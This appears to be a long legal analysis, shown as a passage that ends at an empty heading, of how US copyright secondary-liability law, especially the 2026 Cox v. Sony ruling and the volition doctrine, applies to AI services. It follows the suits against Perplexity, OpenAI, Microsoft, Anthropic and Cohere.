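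The best-known application is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), also called *Cablevision* after the cable company involved. Cablevision planned a video recorder that customers would operate from home, with the recordings stored on Cablevision's own servers for later playback. Television companies sued for direct infringement only. The Second Circuit held that the customer made the recording, just as the owner of a home video recorder does. It distinguished asking a shop assistant to copy something, in which case the assistant makes the copy, from giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically.

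The television companies pointed out that Cablevision chose the channels from which customers could record. The court did not think this was close enough to the copying to make Cablevision responsible, and noted that Cablevision had less control here than in video on demand, where it picked the individual programmes. It left open the possibility that a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else made it.

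The Supreme Court considered a related question in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet, using thousands of tiny antennas that sat idle until a subscriber picked a programme. Aereo argued that its subscribers performed the programmes. Six Justices disagreed, mainly because Aereo closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had meant the law to cover. Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have applied the volition test and found Aereo not directly liable. He reasoned that a service that responds automatically to customers is like a copy shop if they choose the content, whereas a video-on-demand service chooses the content itself.

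An answer engine is hard to place on either side of that line because the user asks the question, sometimes requesting a particular article, while the company's software selects the pages to consult and writes the reply.

### CNN's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity launched its answer engine in 2022. In 2025 it negotiated a partnership with CNN for a news subscription called Comet Plus. The two later ended the agreement, and CNN sued in New York on 28 May 2026. In its complaint, CNN (2026) alleges that Perplexity takes as much of CNN's journalism as it can, and it quotes Perplexity's advertising line "Skip the links". A Perplexity spokesman replied, in Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*, that nobody can copyright facts. That is true, but CNN alleges that the answers also copy its wording.

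CNN's copyright claims against Perplexity fall into two groups. The input claim concerns copies of CNN's articles that Perplexity allegedly keeps in its databases and indexes. The output claims concern what users see, and CNN alleges both direct and secondary liability for them. On 21 August 2026, Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the output claims and left the input claim for later (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint*, 2026).

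Perplexity relies on *Cablevision* to argue that it is not directly liable. When a user types a prompt, software searches a database of billions of web pages, picks out relevant ones and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations (retrieval-augmented generation). No employee does anything after the prompt arrives, so Perplexity argues that the user is the one who acts, like the customer in *Cablevision* who pressed the record button. It notes that several of CNN's examples came from prompts that asked for CNN articles by name. It adds that it would not matter if Perplexity rather than the user selected the sources, because Cablevision selected the channels.

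The comparison with *Cablevision* is reasonable when a user names an article and asks for its text, but much weaker when the user asks an open question. Suppose someone asks what caused a bridge to collapse, and the answer includes four paragraphs of a CNN report word for word. Cablevision's customers always knew which programme they were recording, whereas this user did not choose CNN or ask for a copy of anything. If the user still counts as the one who made the copy, the user is the direct infringer and would be liable for asking an innocent question, because infringement requires no intent.

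A recorder also reproduces whatever the customer tells it to record, while an answer engine determines how much of a source to repeat and how much to paraphrase. Perplexity is not entirely consistent about what determines the output. It argues that the output depends on what the user asks and not on anything Perplexity does. Elsewhere it adopts a line from CNN's complaint that the output depends on the model's size, training data, architecture and training techniques, which users don't choose.

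Perplexity also challenges the evidence. CNN lists nearly 20,000 works but describes the copying of only seven, and Perplexity suspects that CNN wrote the prompts itself for the lawsuit. This objection could hurt the secondary claims more than the direct one. CNN does not infringe its own copyright by copying its own article, so if the user makes the copy and every known user is CNN, there is no known infringement for Perplexity to be secondarily liable for. Perfect 10's claim based on Google's users failed for a similar lack of evidence. Perplexity's logs are the obvious place to look for copying by other users, but CNN can demand them only if the claim survives.

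CNN does not seem to have answered the motion in public, and the court does not seem to have ruled on it by early December 2026. The closest thing to a reply comes from The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, which are suing Perplexity before the same judge, Loretta Preska. In February 2026 Perplexity blamed the newspapers' examples on "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). It had made the same argument against Encyclopaedia Britannica in November 2025. The newspapers answered in May 2026 that Perplexity cannot blame users for the output of a system it built, according to Law360's running file on the case, *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2025).

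That month another New York decision went against an AI company. Several publishers had sued Cohere, whose Command programs also retrieve web pages and can repeat articles word for word. Loeb & Loeb's *Advance Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc.* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the court refused to dismiss the secondary claims or the direct claim over summaries that could replace the original articles. Cohere had not moved to dismiss the direct claim over verbatim copies, so the court did not decide the issue Perplexity raises about them. The ruling also came before *Cox*, which changed the law on the secondary claims. A later section covers a German case in which the court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for outputs.

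### Why the argument cuts both ways

Garhart (2026), in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, observes that most AI companies have relied on fair use, whereas Perplexity argued that it did not make the copies. The argument is attractive because, if users make the copies, CNN can hold Perplexity only secondarily liable, and since *Cox* a contributory claim requires proof that Perplexity intended infringement.

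Perplexity says that CNN has no such proof. It reads "Skip the links" as an offer to save people the work of going through many websites, and "deeper sourcing", a phrase it uses to sell its paid plans, as a promise of better research. It cites *Hikma v. Amarin*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision, for the rule that encouragement to infringe must be clear and affirmative. It also points to the ordinary questions in CNN's own complaint as proof that the service has lawful uses. On the evidence in the motion, Perplexity has the stronger argument on this point. "Skip the links" could well draw readers away from publishers, but it doesn't have to mean infringement, since people can skip a link by reading a lawful summary.

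The outcome of the vicarious claim is less certain. Perplexity disputes only the financial element and does not argue that it lacks control over its answers, which would be hard to argue. Its income depends on the number and complexity of the questions people ask, and it argues that this has nothing to do with whether the answers copy anyone's work. Even business customers who pay per answer pay the same whether or not the answer infringes. But CNN could establish a financial interest by showing that the chance to infringe attracts customers, as the record companies did against Napster.

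If Perplexity itself makes the copies, nearly all of this becomes irrelevant. CNN would not have to show what the company knew, what its slogans meant or whether users came for free articles. Perplexity's state of mind would affect only the amount of damages. Perplexity would have to show that each answer was fair use or copied only unprotectable material, such as bare facts.

The volition argument therefore most helps a company that also expects to win on secondary liability. Before *Cox*, a developer that had received a publisher's letter and blamed its users might still have been liable for knowingly helping them infringe. If courts now accept both of Perplexity's arguments and the vicarious claim also fails, only users would be liable for infringing answers, and publishers would have to rely on the claims about how the company obtained and stored their articles.

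## Cox v. Sony: the Supreme Court's 2026 rule

Perplexity's attempt to pass responsibility to its users depends on *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling about a home internet provider. Cox had about six million subscribers, some of whom shared music without permission. Record companies sometimes sue such people, but there are so many that each lawsuit makes little difference. Sony and the other major labels instead sued Cox for continuing to serve subscribers after learning that they were sharing music without permission.

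### 163,148 notices

The labels hired MarkMonitor, a firm whose software finds illegal uploads and downloads, traces each one to an internet address and identifies the provider behind it. In 2013 and 2014, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices.

Cox says it responded to notices in steps. It sent a warning after the second notice about an account. After further notices, it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and later until the subscriber phoned and listened to a warning. After 13 notices, the subscriber risked losing the service altogether.

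Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement during the period, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. The labels also had statements from Cox employees who found the notices frustrating and did not want to lose subscription revenue by acting on them. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. Both sides could be right if most subscribers stopped infringing when Cox warned them and Cox was reluctant to lose the few who continued.

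A Virginia jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement. The Copyright Act allows damages for each work without proof of loss, up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. The jury found the infringement wilful and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, just under $100,000 each. Cox could not use the section 512 safe harbour because the Fourth Circuit had held in an earlier case that it had not reasonably implemented a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

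In 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim because Cox charged a flat monthly fee. The labels pointed out that the subscribers with the most infringement notices paid more for extra data, but the court answered that people also buy data for lawful streaming and games.

The appeal court upheld the contributory claim, for reasons that Ochoa quotes. The judges accepted that a company must intend infringement and that merely failing to prevent it does not prove intent, but they thought the jury had seen evidence of more than that. Cox knew of specific repeat infringement, traced it to specific users, and kept serving them for the revenue, although it believed they would continue infringing. Cox also had not argued at trial that a notice about past infringement does not show that the same subscriber will infringe again, so the court treated its knowledge as settled. It ordered a new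 trial on damages only.

### Two ways to prove intent

The Supreme Court agreed to hear Cox's appeal on contributory liability and declined the labels' appeal on vicarious liability. On 25 March 2026 all nine Justices voted to reverse, with Justice Clarence Thomas writing for seven of them.

A service provider is contributorily liable, Thomas wrote, only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to it. Inducement requires specific acts of encouragement, such as Grokster's and StreamCast's promotion of their software to former Napster users. A service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use, so the Betamax would not have met that test.

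Cox won easily on both grounds. The labels had no evidence that Cox promoted infringement, which it had discouraged with warnings, suspensions and some terminations. Internet access also has many lawful uses.

Courts already accepted both of these grounds, but now they are the only ones. Knowledge plus material contribution, the test lower courts had used since the *Gershwin* concert case in 1971, is no longer enough to support a claim. Under *Napster*, a provider had a duty to act once a letter identified an infringing file. Thomas's rule does not hold a provider liable merely for knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it. Cox had also asked the Justices to consider whether knowing about someone else's infringement makes a company's own infringement wilful, but they did not decide that question.

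Near the start of the opinion, Thomas wrote more modestly that a company is not liable for merely providing a service to the general public with knowledge that some people will use it to infringe. That was hardly controversial, and it fits the maker of the Betamax better than Cox, which knew which accounts the notices concerned. Defendants will quote the sentence containing "only", but a judge who wants to limit the ruling is likely to quote this more modest version.

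### Silence in one statute, two subsections in another

Thomas stopped at two grounds mainly because the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. He reasoned that Congress ordinarily says so when it wants such liability. The Court had recognised some forms of secondary liability that predate the Act, but it was "loath to expand" them.

He found support in patent law, where Congress has written the rules down. Section 271(b) of the Patent Act (Title 35 of the US Code) makes anyone who actively induces patent infringement liable as an infringer. Section 271(c) covers specially made components and exempts staple articles, an exemption the Court had borrowed in *Sony*. Inducement in copyright corresponds to 271(b), and providing a service tailored to infringement corresponds roughly to 271(c).

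The parallel with patent law is fair, but it does not show that copyright has no third ground. Congress enacted those subsections for patents and nothing similar for copyright. It may have wanted no further liability, or it may have been content to let the courts continue deciding who is liable. Ochoa offers some evidence that it was content. The 1976 Act gives owners the right "to do and to authorize" various acts, and the House committee explained that it included the word "authorize" to remove any doubt about the liability of contributory infringers. Its example was someone who lawfully acquires a film and then rents it out for unauthorised public showings. Thomas did not discuss this history, which Ochoa attributes to textualism, an approach to interpretation that gives committee reports little weight.

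Thomas also cited Justice Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster* for the two grounds. Ochoa points out that Ginsburg spoke for only three Justices, did not use the word "tailored" and did not say that these were the only grounds.

If courts follow patent law further, they may also adopt the *Global-Tech* rule on wilful blindness. A company that encouraged some use of its product, and deliberately avoided confirming that the use was infringing, could then be liable as if it had known. Liability would still require encouragement, so an AI developer that avoids finding out what its users do would be safe from a contributory claim if it never urged them to do it.

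### Sotomayor's narrower route

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win and that contributory liability requires intent, but she objected to the limit on how a plaintiff can prove that intent. The Court had said in *Grokster* that *Sony* was never meant to exclude fault-based rules from the common law, and she considered aiding and abetting one of those rules. Thomas did not address that passage. She also thought it too late to rely on Congress's silence, because the Court had held in 1984 that the Copyright Act allows secondary liability by implication.

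Aiding and abetting requires that the defendant mean to help the wrong succeed. Sotomayor accepted that a court can infer this from knowledge, if the defendant was substantially certain of the result and went ahead anyway. But the knowledge has to be specific, and for this she relied on *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The makers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers, and it lost.

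Cox similarly did not know who was infringing, because a notice identified only the connection used. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to use the connection to infringe again, but not who in the house was responsible or whether it was a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold connections to universities, hospitals, military bases and smaller internet providers, some with thousands of users. Sotomayor concluded that the labels had shown at most that Cox was indifferent, which is not enough for liability.

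It is not obvious why the person's identity should matter so much, because if Cox was practically certain that somebody in a house would go on pirating music, it was practically certain that its service would help a pirate. The requirement makes more sense given that Cox's main sanction was to disconnect everyone in the house. Ochoa, who prefers Sotomayor's approach to the majority's, considers losing internet access a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement.

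### When the provider receives the prompt

An AI developer would find it harder to use Cox's excuse. Suppose a user with a personal account asks a hosted assistant for the full text of a recent novel. The company's computers receive the request before they supply anything, and its logs can tie the request to that account, whereas Cox heard about infringement afterwards from MarkMonitor. The developer can also refuse one request without cutting off the user or the user's family.

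Still, the developer may not know enough for Sotomayor's test. Normally no employee reads the prompt, and it is debatable whether a company knows everything its computers process, as a later section discusses. Even an employee who read the prompt might not be substantially certain of infringement, because a single prompt rarely shows whether the user has a licence or a purpose that counts as fair use.

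The position changes if the user explains that he sells pirated copies of bestsellers and then asks for one chapter after another. If the developer's filter flags the conversation, and an employee reads it and leaves the account open, the developer knows the account, the book and the plan. On Sotomayor's reasoning, a jury could infer that the developer meant to help, just as it could if someone handed a gun to a person he knew would shoot. Developers that sell access to other businesses are in between, because they receive the prompts but the people typing them are someone else's customers, like the users of the regional providers that Cox supplied.

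Under the majority's rule, the contributory claim in the bestseller example fails however much the employee knew, because the developer has not encouraged the user to infringe and a general assistant has plenty of lawful uses. The publisher might still argue that the developer made the copies itself. Publishers could also point out that Thomas described internet providers as having limited knowledge of how people use their services and no direct control over it, which is not true of a hosted assistant. But that description was part of his account of the facts, and the rule he stated applies to any "provider of a service". The Congressional Research Service also expects the ruling to make it harder to sue companies whose tools some people use to infringe, and gives generative AI as an example.

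### Objections and defences

Ochoa's main objection is that the Court treated a continuing service like a sold product. Sony lost contact with its buyers at the sale. A service provider may not know at first which customers will infringe, but it keeps dealing with them, so a court has to ask whether the provider must stop when it learns that a particular customer intends to infringe. Thomas did not discuss the difference. This is probably the weakest point in the opinion, and it matters more for AI than for internet access because a developer's computers do new work for the user with every reply.

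Critics also say that the ruling leaves the section 512 safe harbour without a purpose, because an internet provider that faces no liability has no reason to close repeat infringers' accounts in return for protection. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing under the rule Cox was asking for. Sotomayor gave the example of a customer who tells a provider that his last one cut him off for piracy. The new provider could sell him a connection without risking liability. Goldstein, in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*, endorses her criticism that the majority upset a balance Congress had struck.

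Thomas answered that section 512 only creates defences, and that the section itself lets a company that fails to qualify keep its other defences. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why Congress would write a defence against a liability that did not exist. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) offers a better explanation. In the 1990s the law was chaotic, and some courts had suggested that online services could be liable for users' copying even if they didn't know about it. Cotropia and Gibson argue that Congress had no settled view of what the rules should be, and gave companies minimum protection while the courts worked them out.

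The safe harbour is also still useful to companies that host material. Ochoa expects them to keep removing material when they receive notices, because they could otherwise face direct or vicarious claims, neither of which requires intent. The critics seem to be right that the safe harbour has little use left for internet access providers.

Cotropia and Gibson admit that the majority misdescribed its precedents and strained the ordinary meaning of "intent", but they defend the result because it replaces confused case law with a workable rule. They respond to Sotomayor's example of the shop customer by pointing out that he could tell the power company the same thing and nobody would expect it to cut him off. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association that had filed a brief supporting Cox, also welcomed the decision for its clarity. Ochoa agrees that the rule is clear and should be fairly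 easy to apply. However, Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* warns that a rule that is simple to state may be complicated in practice.

The ruling's effect outside internet access is unsettled. Cotropia and Gibson think it may protect search engines that knowingly link to infringing pages, which would undo much of the "simple measures" rule from *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*. They are less sure about hosts such as YouTube.

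Rub, in *The Cox Shock*, dislikes the decision but doubts it will change much. The Supreme Court took up contributory copyright infringement in 1984, 2005 and 2026, and lower courts were left to decide such cases on their own in the long gaps between. After *Aereo*, several appeals courts kept the volition test by citing Justice Scalia's dissent, and Rub thinks judges could use Sotomayor's opinion in the same way. They could also confine *Cox* to its facts, or make more use of direct liability, vicarious liability and inducement. Rub reports that Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, said the Court had "put little thought" into the consequences. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, replies that the decision neither blessed piracy nor told internet providers to ignore it.

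### The first months

The ruling has most clearly affected similar suits against internet providers. The labels dropped their cases against Verizon and Altice within weeks, and film companies dropped theirs against RCN and WideOpenWest, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. RCN has asked a New Jersey court to dismiss the labels' remaining suit against it, which dates from 2019.

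A jury found the Texas internet provider Grande liable for wilful contributory infringement of more than 1,400 songs (National Law Review, 2026). In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Texas, upheld the finding but threw out the $47 million award (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Sends Grande Case Back to Fifth Circuit After Cox*, 2026). On 6 April 2026 the Supreme Court vacated the judgment and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Cox* (*Grande Communications Networks, LLC v. UMG Recordings, Incorporated*, 2026).

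After *Cox*, the labels have little left to argue against Grande Communications Networks. Grande's *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision in Cox Communications* (2026) quotes the labels' lawyer telling the jury that "the plaintiffs don't need to prove inducement or encouragement of infringement". Grande argues that the labels cannot now change their theory, and that there was also no evidence of encouragement. Van der Sar reports that the labels have offered to abandon the case, but Grande wants a formal victory. The Fifth Circuit does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

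Claims against other kinds of company have had mixed results. On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let a photographer's company, Michael Grecco Productions, continue its suit against Twitter. Grecco alleged that Twitter had ignored takedown notices for 111 photographs, though the judge found that it had sued too late over 38 of them. She took Grecco's allegations as true because the case had not reached the evidence. Applying the old formula, she held that Grecco had adequately alleged that Twitter knew of the infringement and could have taken a simple measure against it. In a footnote, she distinguished *Cox* because Twitter had received detailed notices and done nothing, and because Grecco had called the infringement "willful".

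Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, suspects that the judge had written most of the opinion before *Cox* came out. He finds the distinction unconvincing, since Cox received many notices too. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) gives a more sympathetic reading, in which Cox differs because it at least tried to discourage infringement. That difference is real, but it shouldn't decide the case under the majority's rule. Cox's warnings helped show that it had not encouraged infringement, but a company can also avoid encouraging infringement by doing nothing. The judge herself held that failing to remove the photographs did not show an aim of promoting infringement, and nobody suggests that Twitter lacks lawful uses, so the contributory claim should have failed.

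Her ruling on direct infringement could be more useful to plaintiffs because *Cox* does not affect it. She reasoned that leaving the photographs up after the notices was Twitter's own act, and so could count as volitional conduct. A publisher might make the same argument against an AI developer that keeps supplying a passage after a complaint. In June, though, another California judge rejected a similar argument in *Art Records v. YouTube*, as Goldman notes in an update.

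Meta did better against Eight Mile Style, one of two publishers that sued over 243 songs, many recorded by Eminem. The publishers objected to the music libraries on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and to tools that let users add songs to their posts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the court dismissed every secondary claim. The court held that the publishers had not plausibly alleged that any user infringed these songs with the tools, and that encouraging people to use features with substantial lawful uses is not encouraging infringement. The vicarious claim failed because nothing connected Meta's advertising and subscription income to these particular songs. The direct claim survived because the publishers alleged that Meta itself had stored unauthorised copies in its libraries.

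A host that advertises its tolerance of piracy may get no help from *Cox*. The Ukrainian company Virtual Systems once offered "DMCA Ignored" hosting, a reference to the statute that created section 512. The pay-television company DISH accused it of ignoring more than 500 notices about pirate services and won a $41.85 million default judgment. According to Van der Sar's *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*, a judge in Seattle has since refused to undo the judgment in light of *Cox*.

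Congress could change the rule by amending the Copyright Act. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could define material contribution, set the required level of knowledge or intent, or make some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory. Rub thinks legislation is unlikely, and Ochoa doubts that Congress could agree on a text that satisfies the main interest groups.

### Trademarks

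The Court has not changed its rule for trademarks, which is close to the one it rejected for copyright. In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), a case about generic drugs, it held that a manufacturer or distributor is liable if it keeps supplying someone whom it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. This is easier to prove than what the labels had to show in *Cox*, because "reason to know" is closer to negligence than to intent. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* describes trademark law as distinct, now that the Court has narrowed secondary liability for both copyrights and patents.

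Ochoa expects defendants to attack *Inwood* and appeals courts to disagree about it. Lower courts have a good reason to keep the older rule, because trademark law has a different constitutional basis and a different purpose, mainly to prevent customers from being misled. But he sees no good reason why general principles of secondary liability should differ between trademark and copyright law.

Until that is settled, a developer's liability could depend on whether its user infringes a trademark or a copyright. If a brand owner proves to the developer of an image generator that a customer is using it to design counterfeit labels, and the developer keeps serving that customer, the brand owner can sue the developer under *Inwood*. A photographer who proves to the developer that the same customer is using the generator to copy her pictures would have to show, under *Cox*, that the developer encouraged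 the copying.

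## The New York Times v. OpenAI: a claim built on knowledge

When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, a New York court could still hold a company liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. The Times wrote its secondary claims to fit that rule. It sued Microsoft as well because Microsoft had put at least $13 billion into OpenAI, ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and used those models in its assistant, Copilot.

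Most of the lawsuit concerned direct infringement. The Times alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had copied millions of its articles to train the models, and that their products gave parts of those articles to users. But a court might decide that a user who gets an article out of ChatGPT is the one who copies it, so the Times added a claim "in the alternative". If users were the direct infringers, it argued, the companies had contributed by training the models on its articles, by using training to shape what the models would produce, and by building a system that could give people copies they had no right to. The Times also alleged that the companies knew, or had reason to know, that this was happening.

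In a separate claim that did not involve users, the Times accused Microsoft of contributing to OpenAI's own infringement by building the supercomputer that OpenAI used for training.

The owners of the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and six other regional papers later filed similar suits, as did the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes Mother Jones, and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and IGN.

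### The April 2025 opinion

OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the contributory claims. Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York refused on 4 April 2025, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*. He had to assume at that stage that the publishers' allegations were true, so he decided only that the claims were plausible.

The companies argued that the publishers had to show actual knowledge of specific infringements, or wilful blindness to them, which Stein described as the Ninth Circuit's rule. He held that in the Second Circuit a defendant is liable if it knew or had reason to know. (The Columbia article on contributory infringement instead describes the Second Circuit as requiring actual knowledge.) On Stein's reading, the publishers had to show more than a general awareness that infringement was possible, but not that OpenAI knew of any particular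 infringement.

Stein found it plausible that the companies had constructive knowledge, and perhaps actual knowledge. They knew they were training on copyrighted articles, and OpenAI representatives had talked about disagreements inside the company over copyright. "Widely publicized" reports described people getting copyrighted text out of the products. The Times had also told the companies that their tools infringed its works, which Stein thought supported an inference of actual knowledge. He also accepted the publishers' argument that training on so many articles made it inevitable that the models would display some of them to users.

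The Times's warning is the strongest of these, because it came from the copyright owner and concerned these products. It still gave OpenAI much less information than MarkMonitor gave Cox, since each of MarkMonitor's notices could be traced to an account. The Times could tell OpenAI what its models produced, but not who was asking for it. The argument from inevitability is weaker because it concerns the model's behaviour. A company can be sure that its model will sometimes repeat an article and still not know that any user will do something unlawful.

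The companies also raised the Betamax defence, arguing that their models have substantial lawful uses. Stein thought it was too early to rule on this, because the Supreme Court had full evidence when it decided *Sony* and *Grokster*. He also read those decisions as being about inducement, and thought they did not change the older common-law rule against knowingly helping someone to infringe.

Stein added that OpenAI, unlike Sony, has an "ongoing relationship" with its users because its models answer their prompts. Anderson had reached much the same view of how the Betamax rule applies to AI platforms. Stein also compared OpenAI to Kalem in the *Ben Hur* case because, according to the publishers, OpenAI had supplied the works as well as the means of copying them.

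The companies did not dispute that they had materially contributed to any infringement by users, so Stein did not have to say what OpenAI should have done once it knew of infringement. The publishers' claim would eventually have required an answer to that question.

### Real users or the plaintiffs' own investigators

A contributory claim needs a direct infringer, and the Times's best examples came from its own tests. Exhibit J of its complaint contained more than 100 pages of sample outputs. OpenAI said that the Times had paid someone to exploit a bug with deceptive prompts. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, the Times called this "as irrelevant as it is false" and said the exhibit explained that it had prompted ChatGPT with the first few words or sentences of its articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition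 in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still trying to obtain the prompts and question the consultant in March 2026.

The companies cited *Matthew Bender v. West Publishing* (1998). West published printed volumes of court opinions and argued that customers could use a competitor's CD-ROMs to recreate them. The only person it could name who had was its own lawyer, and the Second Circuit ruled against it. Stein distinguished that case because the court had decided it on the evidence, whereas the Times had only to make infringement by users plausible. He thought the Times's examples and the press reports gave reason to expect that more evidence would turn up.

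In December 2025, Stein, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), allowed Ziff Davis's contributory claim in a few lines, for the same reasons. On Ziff Davis's related claim over removed copyright notices, OpenAI objected that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had obtained the outputs. Stein answered that if ChatGPT produced such text for Ziff Davis, it had plausibly produced it for others. That is a reasonable inference about what the model can do, but weak evidence of how people use it. Most users do not type in the opening of an article and ask for the rest, although a reader who hits a paywall may have those opening sentences on the screen.

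A California judge, Eumi Lee, was stricter at first. Concord and other music publishers had sued Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, over song lyrics. In March 2025 Lee dismissed their secondary claims because they had not adequately alleged infringement by anyone except their own investigators, but she let them amend their complaint. They did, arguing among other things that Anthropic would have had little reason to build filters against reproducing lyrics if nobody had been asking Claude for them. In October 2025 she allowed the claims to proceed.

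When knowledge was enough for liability, a filter was evidence against the developer because it showed that the developer knew about infringement. Since *Cox*, a filter helps the developer because it shows that the developer was discouraging infringement, as Cox's warnings to subscribers did.

By 2026 the publishers in the OpenAI case had evidence about real users. The court had ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang added 88 million logs that predate OpenAI's filter against reproducing articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She also ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal.

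OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' works in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. It also reports that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and that the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. These are one side's figures, and they leave out close paraphrases. If each of the billion people who use OpenAI's models every week had one conversation, that rate would mean about 1,200 reproductions a week. But a 43-word passage does not replace an article, and copying it may well be fair use. Even under the old rule, the publishers would probably have struggled at trial to prove much infringement by users.

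### What the publishers gave up

In June 2026 OpenAI asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling that a claim fails on the allegations alone. It argued that the publishers had pleaded knowledge and material contribution, which the Supreme Court had just ruled insufficient. *New York Times' contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court's standard*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, which follows these cases, called OpenAI's argument "quite strong".

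In *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), filed on 25 June, the Times asked to withdraw its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft were liable for users' infringement, along with its claims that the companies had diluted its trademarks. It did not argue instead that OpenAI had encouraged users to infringe.

The Times did try to save its claim that Microsoft had contributed to OpenAI's infringement, by seeking to allege that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe and provided a service tailored to infringement. The evidence is blacked out in the public version of the filing. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, the proposed complaint accused Microsoft of building the platform exclusively for OpenAI and filling it disproportionately with the Times's works. The Times said it had acted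 within three months of *Cox* and needed no further evidence from the companies.

On 6 August 2026, Stein dismissed the Times's and the Daily News group's material-contribution claims over infringement by users, against both OpenAI and Microsoft. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring those claims again. He also refused to let them add the new theories against Microsoft. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* quotes the main part of the order.

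A later brief, Microsoft (2026), quotes his reasons. He wrote that *Cox* had not created the inducement and tailoring theories, so the newspapers could have pleaded them from the start, and that letting them switch now would mean reopening the search for evidence about Microsoft's intent. This was hard on the newspapers. Until March 2026 knowledge was enough, so they had had little reason to try to prove intent. But proving intent takes different evidence, and Microsoft had spent more than two years defending itself against the easier claim, based on knowledge.

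The order did not dismiss the original claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI infringe. Five days later Microsoft asked the publishers to withdraw the claim, and the Times and the Daily News group did. The Center for Investigative Reporting had already dropped its contributory claim against both companies.

In a separate order, Stein also dismissed Ziff Davis's contributory claim. He had earlier put its claims about newer models, from o1 to GPT-5, on hold, and he dismissed the contributory claim over those models without prejudice. Ziff Davis could therefore sue again over them, but it would have to prove that OpenAI intended infringement.

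A group of authors suing in the same consolidated litigation refused Microsoft's request. They say their complaint already describes a service tailored to infringement, because it calls Microsoft's supercomputer "bespoke" and "tailored". Microsoft answered on 4 September that it had tailored the machine to training models, not to infringement. It added that the authors themselves say in their complaint that OpenAI could have trained on licensed or out-of-copyright works, and that OpenAI could have done so on the same machine. Microsoft seems clearly right on the wording of the *Cox* rule. Stein does not seem to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

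Concord and its fellow publishers had also dropped their secondary claims against Anthropic by late June 2026, according to the blog's post about the Times. Reports differ on whether they dropped the vicarious claim as well as the contributory one. *Cox* undermined only the contributory claim. The publishers suing Cohere, led by Advance Local Media, dropped their contributory claim in July, eight months after it survived a motion to dismiss, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits*. The blog predicts that most of the remaining plaintiffs will do the same. It also predicts that those who turn to inducement or tailoring will probably lose, because they need evidence of intent and AI models have so many lawful uses.

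### What continues

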